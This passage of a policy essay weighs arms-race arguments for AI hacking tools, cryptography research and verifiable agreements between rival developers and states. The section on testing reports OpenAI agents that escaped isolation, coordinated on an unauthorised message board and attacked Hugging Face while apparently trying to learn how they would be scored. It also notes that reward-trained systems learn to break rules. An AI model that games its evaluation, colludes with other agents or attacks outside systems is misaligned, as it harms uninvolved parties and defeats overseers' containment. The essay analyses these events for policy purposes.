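Anthropic's forecast was therefore about right, though this one rival caught up slightly sooner than predicted. Anyone could download a model of roughly this ability seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five months after it released Mythos 5. It is less clear that "many" developers have reached that level. Leading models have also improved since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into the hardest network in every completed run.

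Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's requests, and each successful attack cost about $42. Yet Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot said it had measured the model's ability to write exploits and deliberately reduced it before release. The reduction evidently did not keep the model below Mythos 5 on the ranges.

The argument requires a real rival, and this result is stronger evidence of one than almost anything available about superintelligence, because a public body has measured what the rival's model can do. But the result does not show how much the rival relied on American work. If Moonshot distilled American models, building Mythos may have hastened the event that Glasswing was preparing for. The rival is also a company, which is easier to bargain with than an attacker such as a criminal gang. A gang could not have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, and has it because the company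 chose to publish it.

### Did repairs keep up with discoveries?

A head start helps defenders only if they finish their repairs before it ends. Large companies that own their software did fairly well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. Customers of another Anthropic product used an already publicly available model to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

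Open-source software did much worse. Volunteers maintain a lot of it, although banks, hospitals and Anthropic depend on it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May the model had found 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Outside experts or Anthropic staff had checked 1,752 of them and found that about 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

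It was still early, since software makers conventionally get 90 days before a finder makes a flaw public. By September that excuse mostly no longer applied. The next table covers flaws of every severity. The May figures come from Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance, and the September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

| Open-source flaws | May 2026 | September 2026 |
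|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models had found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Confirmed as fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

In September, Anthropic's public list showed 202 repairs and its dashboard showed 421. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed rose from 6 per cent to 8 per cent by the list's count, or 17 per cent by the dashboard's. But the number still waiting also rose, from about 1,500 to about 2,000. Roughly nine-tenths of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer.

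These numbers probably make things look worse than they are. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Many of the findings are also minor. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, found that maintainers rated only 51 per cent of the findings as serious, while Claude had rated 92 per cent as serious. According to Just Security, attackers have historically exploited only about 5 or 6 per cent of known flaws. But a fix does not protect anyone until users install it, which often takes weeks or months more.

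A five-month head start helps some people much more than others. Suppose attackers get a tool five months after defenders do, and each kind of system takes a certain time to check, repair and update. The repair times here are invented.

| System | Time to repair | Exposed without a head start | Exposed with five months' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 1 month | 1 month | None |
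| Hospital network | 12 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Encryption built into long-lived equipment | 10 years | 10 years | 9 years 7 months |

The head start removes all of the browser's exposure, about 40 per cent of the hospital's and 4 per cent of the equipment's, so money for maintainers and hospital technicians may now do more good than a better tool for finding flaws. Anthropic has reached part of this conclusion, and says it will shift its help from finding flaws to repairing them. The conclusion slightly weakens the arms-race argument, because a more capable model only partly relieves the shortage that holds defenders back.

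### When the test itself does harm

A tester has to run a dangerous tool to learn what it can do, and with AI this can go wrong even if nobody steals or misuses the tool. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of a large number of AI agents, which it believed it had isolated from one another. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

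Hugging Face fought off the attack, though according to The Decoder this took real effort and the help of open-weight models. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that the episode had been foreseeable.

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test, and OpenAI's agents chose it as a target themselves. In the older dispute over Cobalt Strike, the harm came from people who misused the tool. A tester could keep Cobalt Strike inside the agreed network, and if it went further, a person had sent it there. Using a tool privately is harmless to outsiders only if the operator can contain it, and OpenAI, one of the best-equipped operators in the world, did not contain its agents.

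The defence also shows a risk of restricting such tools to a few trusted companies. Hugging Face needed capable models quickly and used ones that anybody can download. If every capable model had been behind a filter that blocks questions about hacking, its staff might have found it harder to show that they were defending against an attack rather than carrying one out.

### Cryptography, where repair takes years

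Most software flaws affect one product, and its maker can patch them. A flaw in a widely used encryption method affects everyone who relies on it, often in equipment that is hard to update. An attacker can also record encrypted messages today and read them once someone breaks the encryption, so a later fix does not protect messages already sent.

RSA, which protects many messages and digital signatures, relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. Researchers measure progress at factoring with published challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that it was then broken twice in one month. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 with Claude.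 The agents adapted existing open-source programs to run on graphics chips in idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

These records are a fairly good argument for testing. American standards have ruled out 1,024-bit keys for most government purposes since the end of 2013, and anyone still using them can switch to longer keys, which these methods still cannot break. A public demonstration gives those users a reason to switch sooner and gives attackers little they could not have worked out themselves. Some people still use the shorter keys after thirteen years, which is also a sign of how slow repair is.

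Later discoveries were more worrying. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic bars Claude from research to break encryption* (2026), which relays a CBS report, models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics used to encrypt online data. Hurried patches then disrupted banks and government agencies, including the one that runs American air traffic control. Using a longer encryption key does not always fix such mathematical weaknesses.

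The New York Times reported in early December 2026, according to Digg's summary, that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team in touch with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also urged people to adopt post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods meant to resist quantum computers (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic bans using Claude to break widely used cryptography*).

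Three days later Anthropic barred all its customers from using Claude to break widely used encryption. CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption* (2026) links the change to concern about AI's growing mathematical skill. The ban applies to verified security researchers too, and covers attacks on both older and post-quantum methods.

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She wants careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This is the most respectable form of the arms-race argument, because a mathematical weakness exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and a state that secretly found one could read other people's messages for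 years without their noticing.

The history of SHA-1, a method used in many digital signatures, partly supports her view. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published a theoretical attack on it in 2005. Nobody carried out a full attack until 2017, so cautious organisations had twelve years to replace SHA-1. Even so, NIST, the American standards institute, allowed itself until 2030 to finish. Suppressing the 2005 result would have deprived defenders of time they badly needed.

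Testing matters most for new encryption methods, because a flawed one is much easier to discard before the world adopts it. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for the post-quantum standards, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Anthropic's ban would stop an outside researcher from using Claude to look for similarly serious flaws in other new methods. The ban keeps a dangerous ability away from criminals, but it also means that other tools, or Anthropic itself, must be used to test these methods.

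The argument for the NSA's request is that AI may have shortened the time between discovering a weakness and exploiting it. Defenders had twelve years after Wang's result because human mathematicians took that long to make the attack practical. If AI can go from a hint to a working attack in weeks, early disclosure no longer gives defenders a long lead, and capable rivals can learn where to look just from an announcement that a method is weak. Frisch and Peierls worried about rumours of the bomb for the same reason. But the NSA has its own interest in secrecy, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, and a weakness known only to it and two companies is valuable to it.

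A short, limited delay seems defensible while the people responsible for banks, phones and power stations prepare a replacement. An indefinite pause by two American companies would help only while nobody else's models were good at mathematics, and the experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that would last perhaps half a year.

### The conditions for each decision

The five conditions give different answers for the four decisions. The table covers ordinary software, for which patches exist.

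| Condition | Build | Use privately | Share with chosen defenders | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a real rival | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is worse if the rival leads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The decision changes the outcome | By some months | For few systems | Where owners can make repairs | Mainly for defenders left out |
| It creates no greater danger | Uncertain | Only with good containment | Probably | Not before repairs |
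| There is no better alternative | Uncertain | Often true | Mostly true | No: wider sharing |

The arms-race argument about hackers cannot by itself justify building Mythos Preview, because security testing, though a good use for the model, was not the only reason to train it. Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came with its skill at writing code. Defenders could also have spent much more on older models first, and the backlog of repairs suggests they would have been busy for a long time. Still, once several developers were producing models at or above this level, a defender without one would have been at a serious disadvantage.

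**Private use** is easy to defend when a company tests its own systems and can contain the tool. After July 2026, a company needs evidence that it can contain the tool. An outside inspection of the test environment costs little compared with a lawsuit from California. A developer that cannot show that its agents will stay inside the test environment should test less capable ones until it can.

The argument is strongest for sharing the tool with chosen defenders. Attackers got access to a comparable tool within months, but by then those defenders had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla alone had repaired 271, though many other repairs were still pending. At least one group gained access without permission, but a general release would have given the tool to everyone. Sharing would work better if the defenders with the fewest staff got access earlier. For cryptography, those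 who run the standards and the largest systems should be told first, in more than one country, because everyone else will see a secret held only by Washington as a weapon.

The argument does not justify **publishing** a hacking tool while most of the flaws are unpatched, because attackers would get it on the same day as defenders and the release could not be undone. Publishing is easier to justify once someone else has published an equally capable model. A school or small company that Glasswing never reached can now use Kimi K3.1 Pro to check its own network, and withholding an American model of the same ability does little to protect it. This does not justify publishing a more capable model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can break into a network that Kimi could not.

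A developer that finds a weakness in an encryption method can announce that the method is weak and when people should stop using it, give the details to those building the replacement, and withhold the working attack. Cryptographers will disagree about how much the warning alone gives away. They will also want an outsider to confirm the weakness, since few banks will replace their systems on an AI company's word alone.

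## Can an agreement replace the race?

The last of the five conditions is that no less dangerous alternative would work as well, and the main alternative is for rivals to agree to hold back. Advocates of racing often reply that nobody could check whether the other side was keeping its word. Some add that a country has to build first, because only the leader gets good terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the democracies to get well ahead before offering China a deal, and Anthropic also expects talks to go best when the United States has a large lead.

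### Does a country have to build in order to bargain?

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, so it bargained from the largest lead possible. That March a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced a plan for controlling atomic energy, much of it Robert Oppenheimer's work. An international authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would keep its bombs until the authority was working, but the Soviet Union would have to let foreigners survey its uranium early on.

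The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. At the end of December, ten countries voted for the American plan in the UN's atomic energy commission. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Stalin's consent.

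The American nuclear monopoly seems to have hurt the Baruch Plan's chances. The plan would have required the Soviet Union to promise never to learn what the Americans already knew, which gave it a strong reason to catch up before negotiating. Milder terms might have failed too, since Stalin distrusted any American scheme for control and had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945.

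The United States was ahead again in the late 1960s, with missiles that carry several warheads and can aim each one at a different target. Engineers call these warheads MIRVs. The first American flight tests took place in August 1968, and the main purpose was to get through the defences that the Soviet Union was building against missiles. When the two countries discussed limits in 1970, each made an offer that the other was likely to refuse:

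- The Americans proposed to ban testing and deployment, with inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV, so only the Americans would have had a proven design.
- The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests. The Americans would have had to take compliance on trust, because a satellite cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile.

The accords of May 1972 therefore left MIRVs out. They limited missile launchers and missile defences. The limit on defences removed the main reason for the American MIRVs, but the United States went on deploying them. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973. Its missiles were bigger than American ones, and the largest could carry up to ten warheads. By the late 1970s many American officials feared that the Soviet missiles could destroy America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Henry Kissinger, who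 had led the negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world".

Simple arithmetic explains his regret. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left to face the other 500. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all 1,000 by firing 200 and keep 800. Once both sides had MIRVs, each had more reason to fear the other's first strike and to fire early in a crisis.

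People who think building helps bargaining have a better example from the 1980s. The Soviet Union had deployed new medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. NATO announced in 1979 that it would deploy similar American missiles unless talks removed the Soviet ones, and it began to do so in 1983. The Soviet negotiators walked out, but in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of this kind, and by 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700. The American missiles probably helped, though so did the arrival of Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons.

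A bargaining chip has to be something its owner can safely hold and then give up. NATO's missiles met that description, and inspectors could watch workers destroy them. A superintelligence might not be safe to hold, because its developer could lose control of it before negotiations begin. Even if the developer deleted the model afterwards, its staff would still know how to train another. Computer chips are better suited to bargaining. The United States can offer China more of them, or threaten to cut them off, without training any model.

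### What inspectors need

The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests shows what makes an agreement possible to check. A country can detect a nuclear explosion in the air from thousands of kilometres away. Underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev, who feared spying, would accept two or three. The two governments left underground tests out of the treaty and agreed to ban the rest.

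For verification to work, inspectors therefore have to be able to tell the banned activity from permitted ones without learning too much else. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed this idea in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which argues that arms control is hardest when a military technology looks like a civilian one and is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Military biology is hard to tell from civilian biology, which is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

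A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors at a national plant would have to guess its owner's intentions. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee avoided this problem by proposing that only an international authority could run such plants. Any secret plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

An AI system leaves three kinds of physical evidence:

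- **Chips.** Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, so governments could record each chip as it leaves the factory and check later that it is where its owner says. China would have to open its own factories to the same counting.
- **Data centres.** A large one needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, and satellites can photograph it. They cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.
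- **Training runs.** An inspector has to know what the chips have been doing, which requires evidence from the chips themselves.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to get that evidence in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). From time to time, each chip would store a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, a short number that nobody can use to work out the weights. The developer would later give an inspector a record of the training run, and the inspector would repeat a few short stretches to see whether they produced the same fingerprints. If the developer had hidden a run, some chips would hold fingerprints that matched nothing in the record.

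The inspector could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 per cent of a data centre's chips took part in a hidden run, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But the check is useless if the owner can tamper with the chips or keep some off the register. To repeat part of a run, the inspector also needs the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets, so the two sides would need a building and computers that neither could secretly control.

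### The optimistic case and the problem of better algorithms

Katzke and Futerman think an agreement not to build superintelligence could be verified much as successful arms treaties have been. They believe a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy, and that only a rich state with access to chip factories and huge data centres could attempt one. Because they consider the race a trust game, they expect reliable verification to be enough to prevent it.

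A secret state project with its own chips and scientists, like the crash programme that the US-China commission recommended, would look different from a company that sells chatbots. Dangerous development at Anthropic or OpenAI would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary business, since both want to build extremely capable AI in the same data centres that serve their customers. Developers also increasingly improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and much of that work uses chips in the same way as serving customers does. An agreement that banned a new Manhattan Project would therefore be easier to verify than one that slowed the companies, although the companies are closer to building dangerous AI.

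Better algorithms create a further difficulty, because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a dangerous system would need a million advanced chips today, and that researchers cut the requirement to a third each year. (These numbers are invented.)

| Years from now | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | About 111,000 |
| 4 | About 12,000 |
| 6 | About 1,400 |

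Any government would notice a million missing chips, but it could easily miss 1,400. Once 1,400 chips are enough to break the agreement, many more countries and companies could break it, so a deal between Washington and Beijing would not be enough.

Supporters of limits can answer that researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a limit on computing should also slow improvements in algorithms. Inspectors could lower the threshold each year. An agreement that works for four years may also be worth having, if safety researchers use the time well. But a government would be wrong to treat chip counting as a permanent solution. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen by two-thirds every year, as the computing needed to train an equally capable AI model has.

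Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could monitor arms control agreements and might let states make promises they cannot later break. That depends on both sides trusting the monitoring AI, which is hard to arrange while they disagree about how to test it.

### Could threats of sabotage replace trust?

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed an alternative that needs very little trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that if a state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying, then corrupt a training run with a cyberattack, and finally bomb the data centre. Every state would expect this, so none would try. The three call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine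 of mutual assured destruction.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of attacks on AI projects already largely deters states from racing for AI dominance, because data centres are large and hard to defend. To make this deterrent more stable, it recommends that governments tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would not kill many people.

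The threat of sabotage has one advantage over a treaty, which is that it gives a state less to gain by racing even if the state expects its rival to hold back. Katzke and Futerman see this threat mainly as a danger, since an attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Both views can be right, because deterrence relies on threats that would be terrible to carry out.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the proposal in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) and doubted its comparison with nuclear deterrence. The two differ mainly in timing. A nuclear state promises to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss. A state that relies on sabotage has to strike before its rival finishes, so it must decide when ordinary AI research has become a bid for domination. If it waits too long, the rival may already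 be too strong, but if it strikes too early, it may attack a company that was only training a better chatbot.

The threat may also be too weak. If a rival has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a project in time and a 70 per cent chance of then stopping it, the project still has a 58 per cent chance of surviving (1 − 0.6 × 0.7). A government that expected to dominate the world might accept those odds. It could improve them by spreading the work over many sites and hiding copies of the weights, which would also make inspection harder. Sabotage would usually delay a project rather than end it, and it would give the victim a new reason to hurry.

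Threats of this kind are probably more useful for enforcing an agreement than as a substitute for one. If two governments had agreed on a limit and how to measure it, a breach would be easier to recognise and punish. Without an agreement, each side has to guess what the other will tolerate.

### What happened in the talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have been arguing since 2014 about the use of AI in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single country can block a new treaty. The same convention did ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely.

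The race argument has come up throughout the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American panel chaired by Eric Schmidt, opposed a global ban on these weapons because it expected Russia and China to break one and saw no good way to verify compliance. Russia has consistently opposed a treaty. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. It later proposed a ban covering only weapons that few generals would want, since one of the criteria is that nobody can stop them once they are launched.

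The commission's concern about verification was reasonable, because a drone that a person steers and one that chooses its own target can be the same machine with different software. The war in Ukraine has made the problem worse, since jamming cuts the link to the pilot and gives both sides a reason to let the drone finish the attack by itself.

But distrust also reinforces itself in such talks, because each military power cites the others' refusal as its reason to refuse. Most of the countries that want a treaty do not lead in the technology. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN committee for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and five voted against it, including the United States and Russia. States had given the Geneva group until 2026 to finish its work, in time for a review conference in November of that year. No treaty that specifically limits these weapons is in force.

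The willing majority could write a treaty without the military powers, as supporters of the ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. That ban made the mines much less respectable, even in countries that stayed out. But it has proved fragile. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never joined.

These talks are a discouraging but imperfect precedent for AI. Armies expect their autonomous drones to obey, so each side sees mostly benefits in having them, whereas losing control of a superintelligence would harm its owner too. Far fewer countries can build a superintelligence, so talks among a small group are more realistic than a conference in which any country can block the result.

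### What AI companies proposed in 2026

In July, *Pacing the Frontier* said that governments and companies "may need the option to buy time" and asked Washington to support international work on the tools they would need to do so. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

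In September Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
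3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei wrote in November that they had begun work. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Fudenberg and Koh pointed out that a company can race for months on unreleased models before its rivals find out, and embedded evaluators address this problem. An evaluator at each American company could confirm to the others that it really had slowed down. Beijing would have less reason to believe an American evaluator at an American company, so the third step would need inspectors whom both governments trust.

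The second step has a legal problem, because competition law exists largely to stop companies from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

The government's own response was much lighter. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

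A promise like this can help in a trust game but changes almost nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company faces no penalty for breaking it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### How would anyone measure a limit?

In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further. Their *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

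They suggest perplexity as the measure, as Pachocki had earlier that month. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. If its loss falls from 2.08 to 1.95, its perplexity falls from 8 to 7, and it predicts text better.

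Under Pachocki's scheme, each company would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. The companies could adopt the same limits one by one, without a formal treaty. OpenAI also published the perplexity of its own models going back to GPT-3.5, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress.

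In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he objected to using loss as a limit for three reasons. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss is also easy to game. And a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead. This last objection seems the most worrying, because the rewards used in reinforcement learning also teach some systems to break rules.

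Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a limit. It compares open-weight models from different dates that have the same perplexity. Their scores on a general index of ability rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, two years under a fixed limit would still produce about one ordinary year's progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly, particularly if companies responded by concentrating on everything the limit did not cover, which would make progress faster than estimated.

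Half speed would still give far more time than the 14-day wait between models that Anthropic has adopted by itself. Perplexity also has an advantage over counting chips, because it improves when researchers find better pretraining methods as well as when they buy more hardware. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who made this point but doubted that perplexity is exactly the right measure. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

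No single measure is both easy to check from outside and close to what people fear:

| What the agreement limits | How outsiders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Factory records and visits | Better algorithms and smuggled chips |
| Size of data centres | Satellites and electricity use | What the chips are doing |
| Computing in a training run | Fingerprints stored on the chips | Better algorithms |
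| Perplexity | Tests on the model before reinforcement learning | Everything it learns afterwards |
| Dangerous abilities | Tests on the finished model | Abilities that the model hides |

An agreement between governments that distrust each other would probably have to start with chips and data centres, because inspectors can count them without seeing a model. An agreement between companies in one country that already have evaluators working inside them could cover perplexity and tests of dangerous abilities much sooner.

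### Why Washington and Beijing are suspicious

David Sacks, now an adviser to Trump, had treated the September accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". When Amodei called for binding laws in November, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an established company wants rules that keep out competitors. Critics who want more regulation had a related worry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and asked why the industry should police itself.

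A leading company does benefit if everyone slows down together. That is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules and for the rules to bind the largest companies most tightly, but it is a poor reason to have no rules. Sacks prefers to let the companies police themselves, which gives them even more freedom to serve their own interests.

China has made a similar complaint about the United States and described pacing as a Cold War tactic. Amodei's plan gives the complaint some basis, since he wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls". A Chinese official could read this as an invitation to stay behind, which is how Stalin read the Baruch Plan.

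The form of an agreement affects who gains. Suppose American models are at 30 on some scale of ability and Chinese models are at 24:

- If both countries freeze their models where they are, the United States keeps its lead of 6 points for as long as the freeze lasts.
- If both must wait 60 days before using each new model to build the next, the lead stays roughly the same.
- If both accept a ceiling of 32, the United States soon has to stop, and China can catch up.

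China has the most reason to favor the ceiling, and the United States the freeze. A ceiling that rises as safety research improves might suit both, particularly if China got more chips for civilian use in return for inspections. Americans who think a lead of a few months decides who rules the world would reject this deal. Those who are more afraid of losing control of AI should be willing to give up part of the lead for it.

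The United States and China made a small start at their September summit in Washington, where Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Xi's remark doesn't commit him to anything, but it makes it harder to argue that only Americans worry about losing control of AI.

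On 6 December Amodei said that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he put the chances of China joining at "very low" but added, "we should try". He thought a more likely outcome was a slowdown without a treaty, in which democracies would constrain China with security measures and export controls, and China would limit its own AI because it threatened the Communist Party. Chinese self-restraint is plausible, since a party that insists on controlling everything has good reason to fear a machine it cannot control. But constraints imposed by democracies may undermine that restraint, because a government that feels held back has more reason to hurry.

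In a trust game, refusing to pause alone is sensible if the rival is likely to race. But if both governments say "only if you do" and neither makes an offer, they will race even though both would rather not. Trump has rejected global regulation, so Amodei's low estimate is a forecast of how China would respond to a proposal that Washington has not publicly made.

John F. Kennedy got around this problem in June 1963 by announcing that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later, American, British and Soviet ministers signed the test ban. The offer carried little risk, because the United States would have detected a Soviet test and could have resumed its own. A president could make a similar offer about large training runs, but today nobody could be sure of detecting a secret one. The tools that the July signatories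 asked for would make detection reliable, and they are worth building even if a government expects China to refuse the offer.
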